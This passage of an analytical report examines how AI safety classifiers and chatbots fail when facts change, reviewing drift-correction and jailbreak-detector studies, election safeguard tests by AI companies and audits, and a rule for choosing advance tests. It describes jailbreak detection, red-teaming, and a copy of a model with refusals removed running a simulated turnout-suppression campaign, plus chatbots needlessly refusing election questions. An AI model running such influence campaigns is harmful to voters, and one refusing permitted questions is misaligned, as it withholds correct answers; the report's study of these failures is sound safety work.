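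The trained model's accuracy fell about as much as one would expect if it had kept applying the old policy. A model that is right 77% of the time and ignores a change to a fifth of the labels will be right about 61% of the time (0.8 × 77%), plus some cases where its errors happen to match the new labels. The comparison therefore mainly shows how much the new labels improve accuracy. Producing those labels still takes work, since a fifth of the library is about 8,000 posts. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the system depends on an accurate, up-to-date library.

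### A correction layer

Sandoval and Topcu leave the classifier unchanged and correct its verdicts. Their method, Regime-Conditional Verification, uses probes that estimate from the classifier's internal state how likely a verdict is to be right. One probe checks "safe" verdicts, where the only possible error is missing harmful content, and another checks "unsafe" verdicts, where the only possible error is blocking harmless content. The system reverses a verdict if its estimated chance of being right is below one half.

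The method was tested with three classifiers on two public datasets, and GPT-5-Nano judged which items broke the deployer's policy. Agreement with the policy rose in all six combinations of classifier and dataset. The largest gain was from 78.7% to 92.0%, for Beaver, and the smallest was from 93.2% to 94.5%, for WildGuard. The method caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful items that the classifiers had passed. The share of harmless items blocked fell in three combinations and rose in the other three, with Beaver's rising from 1.8% to 8.8%.

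The probes can also enforce a new rule. Sandoval and Topcu added a rule against an assistant agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if its reply contains nothing harmful. Two of the classifiers had not been trained on this rule, and on one dataset their recall for it was about 12 percentage points lower than for familiar rules. The correction raised their recall for the new rule to within 1.8 points of that for familiar ones.

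To test repairs after a drift alarm, Sandoval and Topcu simulated 100 episodes in which a new category of harm appeared. In each attempt they refitted the probes with 300 newly labelled items. They accepted the result if recall and over-blocking on a separate 300 items were no more than five percentage points worse than before the drift. Seventy-nine episodes passed within four attempts, with a median of 600 labels in total.

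That success rate makes the repairs look more effective than they were. The new probes had better recall than the old ones in only 44 of the 79 episodes, and the median improvement was 1.4 points. Many episodes may have passed because the drift had done little harm. With more labels, 87 episodes passed. The other 13 failed even with all the available labels, which suggests that the classifier itself needed retraining.

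### Retraining on the classifier's own labels

Labels are usually the most expensive part of retraining. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tried to do without new ones. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month's data with correct labels. Every week after that, they used the latest detector to label the new messages, then retrained it as if those labels were correct.

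| Detector | Jailbreaks caught, with 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on correct labels | 99.7% |

Without updates, the detector's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Retraining the detector on its own labels worked because jailbreaks changed slowly. It could recognise a new version that resembled the old ones, and training on that version helped it recognise the next. The dataset probably made this easier than it would be in practice. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 texts, which the researchers sampled repeatedly and combined with different harmful requests. As a result, a text from one week often reappeared the next.

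After a sudden event, the same process can make the safeguard worse. In the invented example from the first section, the classifier catches 40% of 5,000 harmful messages of a new kind. If it then trains on its own labels, 2,000 of them enter the training data as harmful and 3,000 as harmless. The next version learns that such messages are usually harmless, and each further update reinforces the error.

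Piet and colleagues found signs of this when they started with only one week of correct labels. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, compared with 98.0% for one that was never updated and 99.8% for one retrained on correct labels. They ran this version of the experiment only once, so the half-point difference may be due to chance, but self-training clearly didn't help. Retraining on only the half of the messages the detector was least certain about didn't help either.

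The self-trained detector also caught only 10% and 14% of successful attacks from two computer-generated types that were absent from its data. A separate method, which tests whether a suspicious prompt also gets other harmful requests answered, caught 51% and 79%. This method could alert staff to new attacks, which they would then label for the main detector.

Self-training can't repair concept drift, which is a change in the correct label for a given message. Piet and colleagues assume that such changes never happen. A system that learns from its own past verdicts gets no evidence that a helpline has closed or that a court has overturned a voting rule.

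### Choosing which messages to label

If people label some recent messages, the operator can focus the update on the ones the classifier gets wrong. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) updated a toxicity classifier with 800 recent comments. The target mix was 60% toxic comments the classifier was likely to miss, 25% harmless comments it was likely to flag, and 15% comments it was unsure about. *DriftGuard* compared this update with no update and with an update on 800 random comments, balanced between toxic and harmless. One test used later comments from the same source as the training data, and the other used DynaHate, a collection of hate speech written to be difficult for classifiers.

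| Update | Later comments: toxic ones caught | Later comments: misses, as a share of all comments | DynaHate: toxic ones caught | DynaHate: misses, as a share of all comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 7.7% | 71.1% | 15.9% |
| Random | 85.0% | 5.0% | 81.7% | 7.9% |
| Weighted towards likely errors | 87.8% | 6.1% | 85.2% | 8.1% |

The figures for the random update are inconsistent. On the same test set, misses as a share of all comments should equal the share of toxic comments times the miss rate. The first and last rows imply that half of the later comments were toxic, so catching 85.0% of those would mean missing 7.5% of all comments rather than the reported 5.0%. If 5.0% is correct, the random update caught 90% of toxic comments and did better than the weighted one. The DynaHate results have the same inconsistency. The study is therefore evidence that updating on recent labelled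 comments helps, but not that the weighted selection is better.

Some of the improvement may also come from a new threshold. After each update, Xin and colleagues reset the threshold on recent comments, aiming to catch 85% of toxic ones, and the weighted update caught almost exactly that share on DynaHate. The published accuracy implies that the classifier then flagged about 71% of harmless comments, up from 63%. The method also didn't save much labelling, because it used the true labels of all the candidate comments to choose among them.

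### An update that never reaches next year

A model can also do well on the newest data and still fail on whatever comes next. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a small language model to show this. They marked multiple-choice questions with a year from 2024 to 2027 and trained the model to imitate three patterns of behaviour, which they call conditional policies. One answered questions marked 2024 and refused later ones, another answered up to 2025, and the third up to 2026. The model's behaviour was then approximately a mixture,

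P(answer | question) = Σ_i w_i P_i(answer | question),

where P_i is one of the three patterns and w_i is how often the model follows it. Barzdukas and colleagues then rewarded correct answers, first on questions marked 2025 and later on questions marked 2026. This mainly changed the weights w_i.

| Stage | Most common pattern | Accuracy on 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | Answers up to 2024 (78%) | 0% |
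| After training on 2025 | Answers up to 2025 (81%) | 0% |
| After training on 2026 | Answers up to 2026 (96%) | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, because all three patterns refuse questions marked 2027. Rewarding answers to questions marked 2026 therefore could not favour a pattern that also answers those marked 2027. The model didn't lack the knowledge to answer, because the questions for every year came from the same collection.

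Barzdukas and colleagues present the experiment as an existence proof and stress that it is small and artificial. It shows that good results after each update don't guarantee good results the following year. It doesn't show that ordinary training creates such patterns, or that any safeguard in use has them. The researchers suggest that, if such failures turn out to be likely, developers keep references to time out of training tasks as far as possible. That could be awkward for chatbots, which need today's date to answer questions about deadlines.

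### Who can make the repair

A deployer that uses an old model through an API can write overrides, change its own system prompt and put another classifier in front of the model, but it can't retrain the model unless the provider offers that. If the classifier is also behind an API, a correction layer can use only the classifier's confidence score, which is a poor guide to what the classifier missed. A newer model has more recent knowledge, but the deployer has to test its own safeguards again after switching.

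A downloaded classifier is easier to repair in principle, because the deployer has the weights and can retrain them or add a correction layer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, has a licence that lets anyone modify it. But the maker may never release another version, and a new release doesn't change the copies already in use. To make the repair themselves, deployers need computing power, labelled messages and someone who notices when the rules have changed.

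The effort can be worthwhile. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Meta's downloadable detector PromptGuard missed 13.1% of the jailbreaks in Piet and colleagues' dataset, while their own detector, trained on one month of that data and never updated, missed 2.0%. Their detector benefited from training on data from the same sources as the test, but so would a deployer that labels its own traffic. A deployer without the staff to label traffic can still have its product decline questions on a subject such as voting and refer people to an official source. This withholds many correct answers, and someone still has to check that the link works.

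## What companies and regulators do before elections and other known dates

Companies can more easily make sure a referral link works when they know when people will need it. Most election dates are public months or years ahead, and AI companies use that time to test safeguards, add referrals and arrange for fresh data. Anthropic has published scores from some of its election tests. OpenAI and Google described their measures for the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 but gave no scores.

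### Anthropic's tests in 2024

Anthropic began testing its models for election risks in the summer of 2023. Anthropic's *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024) describes a cycle of four steps:

1. Outside experts question the model, first as an ordinary voter would and then as someone trying to misuse it. They record the answers and write down the correct ones.
2. A language model writes hundreds of similar questions, which software can put to several models within minutes.
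3. Staff change the model's training, the system prompt or the company's policies.
4. They repeat the tests.

The experts checked accuracy by asking, for example, which forms of voter identification Ohio accepts and how someone in Cape Town can register. An earlier version of Claude sometimes gave wrong or outdated answers about registration and voting requirements. Anthropic and the experts identified about ten fixes. One of the experts worked at ISD, which later published its own audit.

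The automated questions were less reliable. Anthropic checked a random sample of 64 from more than 700 questions about elections in the European Union and found 89% of the sample relevant. Relevance alone doesn't make a question reliable, since the answer stored with it can still be wrong.

After Anthropic added the knowledge cutoff to the system prompt, it measured a 47.2% improvement in how often the model mentioned the cutoff when it should. It also trained the model to refer people to authoritative sources and measured a 10.4% improvement in referrals. That second figure compares Claude 2 with Claude 3 Opus, which differ in much more than this training, so part of the gain may have other causes. Neither figure measures whether the answers were correct. A model that says its knowledge ends in August 2023 does what the system prompt change was meant to achieve, even if it gives an outdated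 deadline.

By the end of 2024, Anthropic had completed over a dozen rounds of expert testing. It tested its models before elections in India, South Africa, Mexico, the United Kingdom, France and the European Union, and ran daily tests on misinformation during the US election period. Companies cannot always plan such tests far in advance, since they had only three weeks' notice of the early French election.

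Customers can also use Claude through other companies' cloud services, without using Anthropic's own app or seeing its banners. According to Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024), the company worked with Amazon and Google to detect election-related harm from those customers. It also planned for possible abuse scenarios before election day, but it didn't publish the scenarios or what it learned from them.

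### What the scores of April 2026 measure

Anthropic published a new set of scores on 24 April 2026, about six months before the midterms.

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | What the score measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 policy prompts | 100% | 99.8% | Whether Claude declines harmful requests and helps with legitimate ones | Whether the help is accurate |
| Simulated influence operations | 94% | 90% | Whether Claude resists manipulation over a whole conversation | Tactics the simulation doesn't include |
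| Over 600 questions about the midterms | 92% | 95% | Whether Claude starts a web search | Whether it finds the right page and gives the right answer |
| Political even-handedness | 95% | 96% | Whether opposing prompts get equal treatment | Whether either response is true |

Scores on the policy prompts are already near the maximum. A model that declines all 300 harmful requests could still fail on up to about 1% of similar ones, because 300 is a limited sample. The prompts also follow patterns Anthropic had already seen in real use, so they can't test how Claude would handle a kind of misuse that first appears in the last week of a campaign.

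In the influence tests, a simulated user works towards a goal step by step, as someone running fake accounts might. This gradual approach is probably harder to resist than a single open request, which would explain the lower scores.

The search test bears most directly on outdated answers. Anthropic concluded that people asking about the midterms "are consistently routed to up-to-date information". The scores support a weaker conclusion, because a search can also return an old page. If s is the share of questions for which the model searches, then

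P(right) = s × P(right | search) + (1 − s) × P(right | no search).

Suppose a model searches the web on 95% of questions, and is right 70% of the time when it searches and 50% of the time when it doesn't. Its overall accuracy is 69%. Searching on every question would raise that to only 70%, but finding better pages, so that it was right after 90% of its searches, would raise it to 88%. When a model already searches most of the time, its overall accuracy depends almost entirely on how often it is right after searching, which Anthropic didn't report.

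IFPG's audit of October 2026 found that about a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated. If Claude still searched for at least 92% of such questions, at most 8% of its answers came without a search, so at least three quarters of the wrong or outdated ones must have followed a search. This assumes that IFPG's questions resembled Anthropic's and that its set-up let Claude search, neither of which is certain. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that in one case Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, and that Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of the findings.

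### Later tests of misuse

Anthropic repeated the 600 policy prompts in July. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model and its safety tests, gives results for five models. Each declined at least 99.3% of the harmful requests and at most 0.33% of the legitimate ones.

Scores this close to perfect leave little room to show improvement, though the prompts can still reveal a decline. Anthropic also added a harder test with 12 scenarios in which a simulated user gradually escalates. For example, the user may work towards targeting voters by psychological profile, writing code to clone an official's voice, or turning invented claims about an election into viral posts. Anthropic ran each scenario ten times, with different simulated users and conversation lengths. The models responded appropriately in 87–93% of these conversations. The margins of error were three to six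 percentage points, so the scores don't establish which model is best.

The Claude app's system prompt didn't make a consistent difference either. Sonnet 5 scored 91% without it and 87% with it, while Opus 4.8 scored 90% without it and 93% with it. These differences may be due to chance, but the test offers little evidence that a system prompt makes up for weak refusals.

Another test in the same document estimates the damage that could follow if the refusals failed. Anthropic removed most of the refusal training from a copy of Opus 5 and had it run a several-week campaign on simulated social networks, which could ban its accounts or limit its posts. In one scenario, the goal was to depress turnout for a candidate. The copy's median score over eight attempts at the hardest level was 23.5 out of 32, compared with 21.0 for Opus 4.8. Anthropic judged that a real campaign would still need substantial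 human direction. The normal version of Opus 5 refused the task.

These election tests in the July document all concern people who want to misuse Claude. None measures whether Claude searches, or whether it gives an ordinary voter the right date.

### Which models people used on election day

Anthropic replaced its models several times between the April tests and the election. On 30 June it made Sonnet 5 the default for its free and Pro plans (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5*, 2026). It released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September and Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* and *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5*, 2026). The free version of Claude switched to Sonnet 5.5 the same day (Willison, *Claude Sonnet 5.5*, 2026).

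So people who asked the free version of Claude about the midterms in October weren't using Sonnet 4.6, the model that Anthropic tested in April and that de la Fuente and colleagues tested in ISD's audit. Each model's tendency to search comes from its own training, so the 95% for Sonnet 4.6 is weak evidence about Sonnet 5.5.

Newer models usually know more recent facts, but they don't necessarily resist misuse better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model scored slightly below Opus 5 on election tests, within the margin of error, and did worse in long conversations about influence operations. A copy of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training was also better than its predecessor at running a simulated campaign. Because Anthropic had repeated the tests, it knew that the model it released six weeks before the election was more capable of this kind of misuse and resisted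 it less well.

On 14 October, Anthropic published an even-handedness score of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and the small model Haiku 5.5, up from 95–96% in April. Part of the increase may come from changes to the test, since Anthropic wrote in the July document that scores change between publications because it updates its evaluations. The July version used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with a Claude model as the grader.

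*Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, points out that the October announcement omitted the number of pairs, the grader and the margin of error. In the site's own test of Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, a grader from outside Anthropic judged the models even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. With so few pairs, even a perfect result is compatible with a true rate of about 90%, so the test can't confirm Anthropic's figure, though it did cover models that people were using that month.

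ChatGPT also changed. ISD tested GPT-5.5 in June, but in late September Willison found that ChatGPT's free version was running on a model called Luna 5.6. OpenAI's election statement contains no scores for either model.

### OpenAI's shift from referrals to live data

During the 2024 US presidential election, OpenAI mostly had ChatGPT refer people to other sources. ChatGPT referred people who asked how or where to vote to CanIVote.org, and OpenAI (2024) estimates that it did so about a million times in the month before the election. From election day, it told people who asked for results to check news agencies, about two million times on that day and the next by OpenAI's estimate. ChatGPT also rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of Trump, Harris, Biden and the two vice-presidential candidates in the month before the election.

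These totals show that the safeguards worked some of the time, but not how often ChatGPT answered a voting question without a referral or how many forbidden images it produced. A safeguard that caught 90% of forbidden requests and one that caught half could both have rejected 250,000 of them. OpenAI wrote five days before the election that its teams were "actively testing" the safeguards, but it gave no results.

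The news site Proof News tested whether four chatbots now sent voters to trustworthy websites, as the companies had promised, by asking them six questions that chatbots had previously answered inaccurately. The resulting article, *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, also reported some improvement. When asked where to vote in a Philadelphia postcode, ChatGPT now named a government website and a working phone number. In January, an OpenAI model reached through the API had pointed to vote.org, which isn't an official source. The test produced only 24 answers, enough to show that referrals sometimes failed but too few to show how often.

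For 2026, OpenAI brought the information into ChatGPT itself. An update of 20 October describes three changes:

- ChatGPT displays registration rules, deadlines and voting locations from Democracy Works, in several languages and with links to official sources.
- After polls close, it shows live vote counts from The Associated Press for elections in the United States and Brazil.
- When someone requests an image that depicts election interference or may discourage voting, it produces a cartoon-like illustration instead of a realistic picture.

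Like a referral, live data helps only if ChatGPT recognises that a question is about voting. The timing also limited the benefit, because by 20 October early voting was under way in many states and some registration deadlines had passed. IFPG's October audit can't show how well the new data worked unless one separates the answers given before the data arrived from those given after.

The change to images is a compromise between missing harmful images and blocking harmless ones. Users can still make satire, and other people are less likely to mistake a cartoon for a photograph of something that happened. But the rule works only if the software detects the connection to an election. A realistic picture of a flooded street could keep people at home on election day, and the request for it might not mention voting or a candidate.

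OpenAI also bans political advertisements and mass-produced campaign messages, and it evaluates its models for political bias.

### Google and companies with few published plans

Google restricted Gemini's responses to election questions in 2024 and applied similar limits to AI Overviews, the written summaries above its search results. These limits protected users from outdated answers but also withheld correct ones. In June 2026, Tech Policy Press found that Gemini and Google's AI Mode now answered election questions, while an ordinary Google search still left out AI content.

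Google planned to provide official data in all these products by September. *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) lists polling locations, registration deadlines and live results from The Associated Press, along with new limits on misleading election images. *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (Democracy Works, 2026) adds that the data would reach Search first and the Gemini app "soon". The data covers federal, state and local elections in communities of more than 5,000 people, so someone asking about a school board in a smaller town might still get an answer from an old web page.

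OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all now depend on Democracy Works, either for data or for the TurboVote link in Claude's banner. A correction or mistake there can reach users of all three companies at once. Smaller deployers can get some of the same data, because Google offers the voting locations free through an API. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model therefore doesn't have to rely on what the model learned in training for polling places.

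Other companies published much less. On 10 June, Tech Policy Press found the following:

| Company | Published plans for its AI products in the midterms |
|---|---|
| Meta | An election statement, but nothing about safeguards for Meta AI |
| Microsoft | No apparent update since the previous election |
| xAI | No clear election policy |
| Perplexity | A ban on use for campaigns; its election page from 2024 was inactive |

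A missing policy doesn't prove that a company did nothing, and some may have announced plans later in the year. Senator Mark Warner had recommended measures against deceptive election content in a March letter to technology companies, but they didn't have to follow his advice.

Companies with published plans also had problems. The day before the election, McQue (2026) reported for NPR that chatbots were recommending candidates, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny, NPR tested five chatbots, and four of them provided lists of candidates to vote for. Microsoft and Meta responded to NPR with general statements. SpaceX, which owns xAI, did not respond.

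### Public rules and exercises

Regulators have concentrated on platforms where people share content. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to elections. The European Commission's guidelines of March 2024 recommend a dedicated team for each election, a procedure for incidents during the campaign and a review afterwards. They also cover the risks of generative AI. A company may choose other measures if it can show that they are equally effective.

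On 24 April 2024, six weeks before the European Parliament election, the European Commission held a stress test with platforms, national regulators and civil society groups. Participants discussed how they would respond to fictional scenarios of manipulation. Germany's regulator held a similar exercise in January 2025, three weeks before a federal election. These exercises can reveal that nobody knows whom to call when a false video spreads, but they don't show how many such videos a classifier misses or whether a chatbot has been updated with a new election date.

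The law applies to chatbots mainly when they are part of a large search engine, as Copilot is in Bing. A stand-alone chatbot is subject to the strictest duties only if the Commission designates it as a very large service.

In Britain, false rumours spread online after the murder of three children in Southport in July 2024, and riots followed. The Oversight Board later criticised Meta for taking about a week after the violence began to activate its crisis protocol. Meta could not have known the date of the riots in advance, but it could have decided beforehand which signs would activate the protocol. In June 2025 Ofcom, the British regulator, proposed that some online services prepare a crisis protocol in advance and analyse their response afterwards. The proposal applied to services on which users share content, so it would not cover a chatbot that only answers one person at a time.

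The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2023, covers all AI systems, including chatbots. It recommends that organisations monitor systems in use and plan how to collect user feedback, respond to incidents and recover from them. The framework is voluntary, and each organisation chooses what to measure, how often to measure it and what counts as a failure.

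### Dates other than elections

No AI company appears to have published a safeguard test tied to any other known date, such as the day a law takes effect. Such a test would be easier than an election test in one respect, because a new law is usually public before it applies, but nobody knows the winner of an election in advance.

Companies have instead published corrections made after an event. One is the notice about US export controls in the system prompt for Claude Opus 5. The passage that Willison (2026) quotes tells Claude to confirm the suspension if asked and not to deny it. It also warns that things may have changed since, and tells Claude to search for newer information when it can. This makes the notice less likely to cause an error when it goes out of date itself.

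Anthropic's correction for the closed eating-disorder helpline has no published test of its own. The July document reports that Opus 5 gave a harmless response to 96.89% of risky requests about disordered eating through the API and 99.67% in the Claude app. A response counted as harmless can still name the closed helpline. Anthropic encourages companies that use the API to add similar corrections to their own system prompts.

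## Should safeguards be tested ahead of predictable events?

Testing the helpline correction would take a few minutes. Someone asks the deployed product where to get help with an eating disorder, then calls the number it gives. Yet companies publish hardly any tests of this kind outside elections. The argument for running more of them, and running them before an event instead of after it, has five premises:

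1. People can foresee enough of the changes that break safeguards.
2. A test written before the change can reveal the failure.
3. The company can repair the fault in time.
4. Testing ahead prevents harm that a fast reaction would not.
5. The side effects are acceptable.

The argument for testing safeguards in advance may justify a test before a new voting law takes effect but not before a war, because a premise can hold for one kind of event and fail for another.

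### Which changes people can foresee

| What people could know beforehand | Documented cases |
|---|---|
| The date | New voting rules in Minnesota and Arizona; the launch of the 988 crisis line |
| The kind of event, but not the date | Biden's withdrawal; the shooting of Trump; the early French election; the closure of a helpline; the Pennsylvania court ruling on mail ballots; the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 |
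| Neither | The effect of COVID-19 on sepsis alerts; the link between the name "Luigi" and violence |

Most of these cases are in the middle row, where a company can know what to test but not when it will need the result.

The capture of Nicolás Maduro is hard to classify as predictable or unpredictable, because the answer depends largely on how broadly one describes the event. Hardly anyone would have planned a test for a US raid on Caracas, but leaders lose office suddenly every year, and a test for that kind of change could have covered Venezuela. Biden's withdrawal was an extraordinary political event, but Alexa only had to handle a new name in a familiar question.

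This sorting benefits from hindsight, and the cases are a biased sample because journalists, who pay close attention to politics, found many of them. In the spring of 2024, a team at Amazon could have listed hundreds of possible events, with no sure way of knowing which would matter. But a team doesn't have to guess the right event if its test questions leave the name blank. The same questions then work for a running mate, a rival from the same party or a candidate in another country.

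Some changes are already scheduled. De la Fuente and colleagues note that Arizona's limit of five calendar days for fixing a signature applies only to the elections of 2024–2026. Unless lawmakers extend it, a correction a company makes now could be wrong by the next election. Early in 2026, Arizona also moved that year's primary from 4 August to 21 July, but Meta's model still gave the old date in June.

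Jevin West, who co-founded the Center for an Informed Public at the University of Washington, raised a different doubt when he told The Washington Post that voting is "not something that's changing that quickly". The article that quotes him, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), found errors that no recent event explains. ChatGPT, for example, listed a US Senate race in Missouri that didn't exist, although Senate seats come up for election every six years. Testing only for changes would miss such errors, so these tests can't replace ordinary accuracy checks.

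For real surprises, a company can look for weak points instead of events. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, a 2026 case study of how COVID-19 upset prediction models, suggests measuring how far a model depends on a single input:

C = importance of the main input / total importance of all inputs.

If C is above 40%, the model may be vulnerable, unless other important inputs have stayed stable. The thresholds come from a single observed case, and a language model has no short list of inputs to rank. But the idea also applies to safeguards. A safeguard that depends entirely on a list of names is fragile no matter which politician enters the race next.

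### What a test written beforehand can reveal

The clearest evidence that such tests can work comes from medicine. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) simulated how medical images would change with a different scanner or with patients of the other sex, then compared how classifiers performed on the simulated images and on real images of that kind. The simulation correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall for every combination of model and scanner, and for 83% of combinations when the patients' sex changed.

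Anthropic's election tests of April 2026 gave scores of 90–100%, but chatbots did worse when Schaul and Duncan tested them in October. They asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every US county and analysed more than 3,000 of the guides. The chatbots didn't name the congressional district in 48% of the guides, and named the wrong one in 22% of the rest. Claude gave a wrong district for more than one address in five.

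These results don't contradict Anthropic's scores, because none of its tests measured whether Claude found the right district. Even a test on the right subject can miss a failure if its questions are too direct. In Utah, voters are supposed to write a four-digit identification number on their mail ballot, but a ballot without it can still count if the signature matches. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers explained the exception. When they asked three broader questions about voting by mail, only nine of 36 answers mentioned the number, and only four explained the exception. A test made up of direct questions would have missed that most voters who asked more generally would not have learned about the rule.

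CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, can prove that a weakness exists but can't guarantee that none does. A failed test is therefore stronger evidence that a system has a weakness than a passed test is that it has none.

When a chatbot fails a test that uses invented news, the failure is weaker evidence of a problem, because the chatbot may have good reason to doubt the news. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, asked four models whether individual news passages from after their knowledge cutoffs were fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the invented passages, but also 46% of the genuine ones. A chatbot that rejects a mock report might also reject the real news, or it might accept the report if a second source confirmed it. The result also depends on the task. When models had to make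 a forecast from the passages instead of checking them, they questioned the invented event in only 4–6% of their explanations.

A model that accepts a mock report may also treat it differently from information it learned in training. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, gave false facts to a small model, Qwen3-8B. When the untrained version accepted a fact, it almost always cited the prompt as the source. Training made this less common, but the reduction was smaller for events after the model's cutoff. A mock report therefore tests how a chatbot handles news that someone gives it, which is only part of what happens when real news breaks.

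Testers who replay a real event don't have to invent one, but a newer model's training data already includes what happened. They could tell the model to reason as if it were still June 2024. However, *TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) reports that models routinely use later information in such reasoning, so a chatbot might treat Harris as a candidate only because its training data shows that she became one.

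Many useful tests don't require invented news. Harris had been vice president for years before her 2024 presidential campaign, so anyone at Amazon could have asked Alexa about her in June 2024. Checking whether a link works or whether a classifier flags a politician's name doesn't require invented news either.

### Whether there is time for a repair

A company can finish the work before an event only if

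notice ≥ time to test + time to repair + time to test again.

All three steps can be done in an afternoon for a missing name, but they may take longer for a classifier. Anthropic needed several weeks to revise its biology classifier, and France had three weeks' notice of its early election in 2024. A similar revision started the day Macron announced the election might not have been ready before the vote.

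A repair can also make a product less useful. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studied systems that answer only when they are confident enough. In one experiment, the right answers changed while the questions stayed the same. With a 5% shift, new labels restored precision to about 91%, but the system answered only about half as many questions. With a 10% shift, it stopped answering.

These limits are a reason to start before anyone knows the date. Staff can immediately make repairs that are correct both before and after the event. An override for Harris would have done no harm in June 2024. A sentence in the system prompt calling her the presidential candidate would have been false until late July, so staff could have written it in advance but not used it until the news came.

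If a company can't fix a fault before the event, it can switch off the affected feature. Amazon paused Alexa's ability to create voter guides after Schaul and Duncan reported their findings to the company. The pause also removed any correct information in the guides. A company that plans a pause in advance can make it narrower, perhaps dropping only the lists of candidates and keeping the answers about polling hours.

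### Testing ahead compared with reacting fast

Amazon had an override for Harris in place within two hours of the video, but the fault had gone unnoticed for 43 days. If the number of wrong answers per day is constant, then

total wrong answers = wrong answers per day × (days unnoticed + days to repair).

The failure lasted about 1,034 hours, or 43 days. Halving the repair time would have shortened the failure by one hour, while finding the fault after a week would have shortened it by 36 days.

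This is an argument for finding faults sooner, whether by testing ahead or by better monitoring. Monitoring could also catch failures that nobody had foreseen. But drift detectors such as Leong's are weakest when the right answers change but the questions stay the same. *Available Guardrails* reports that its monitoring detected a 2.5% shift of this kind within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time, which was too slow to protect people the system had already answered.

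In practice, advance testing and monitoring overlap. A set of paired prompts that a company writes in May and runs every day until November is both an advance test and a monitor. The advance work is choosing the names, writing down the right answers and deciding who acts on a failure.

A fast reaction also depends on someone reporting the fault and the company acting on it. OpenAI told Schaul and Duncan that it fixes issues when it learns of them. But when Grok gave false ballot deadlines, state officials complained that X took ten days to correct them even after learning they were false, according to the Minnesota television station KARE 11.

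Waiting is reasonable when a failure is obvious and easy to undo. Reddit's filter for "Luigi" sent the wrongly flagged post straight to a moderator, who could approve it, so an advance test would have gained little. But if a voter misses a registration deadline because of a chatbot's wrong answer, a correction a week later comes too late for that voter. Testing ahead is most useful where a failure would be both silent and irreversible.

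### Over-blocking, politics and tuning to the test

A company that finds a possible failure may respond by blocking too much. Shortly after the shooting of Donald Trump, Google's chatbot refused to answer questions about it. Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt* linked the refusal to an earlier company policy, which was written for a different situation. Tests therefore need legitimate questions as well as harmful ones, and the company should count a needless refusal as a failure.

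Choosing what to test is also a political decision. If a company simulates the withdrawal of one party's candidate but not the other's, a leaked test plan could look like a prediction or a wish. CSET calls red-teaming highly subjective, because a company's predictions determine which scenarios it tries. A fixed rule would reduce suspicion. The company could run the same scenario for every party above a certain share of the vote and publish the questions with the names left blank. Someone would still have to choose the threshold, and small parties will object to it.

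Developers may also train a model to do well on the test without making it more reliable. Sutradhar and Roger, for example, trained a model against one of their measures of belief and warn that this made their later results harder to trust. To reduce this risk, a company can keep some of its test questions from the staff who train the model and ask outsiders to write new ones before each election.

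The questions cost little to run. De la Fuente and colleagues paid an average of 1.7 cents per ordinary answer from the cheapest model and 17.5 cents from GPT-5.5, so putting all 300 ordinary questions to GPT-5.5 cost about $53. The larger expense was the time researchers spent compiling the correct answers and analysts spent judging the responses. A company that repeats the test can reuse most of that work but has to check that the stored answers are still correct.

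### A rule for choosing tests

No company can test for everything, so it needs a way to choose. Let C be the cost of a test, p the chance that the event happens and the safeguard then fails, q the chance that the test finds the fault in time, and H the harm that an early repair avoids. The test is worth running if

C < p × q × H.

All the numbers in the following example are invented. A company is considering a test for the case that a party replaces its candidate. It puts the chance of a replacement at 5% and the chance that its safeguard would then fail at 40%, so p is 2%. The test would find the fault 70% of the time. Without it, 100,000 people would get a wrong answer before anyone noticed. The company values the harm at $20 per person, so H is $2 million. The expected benefit is

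0.02 × 0.7 × $2,000,000 = $28,000,

and a test that costs $10,000 is worth running.

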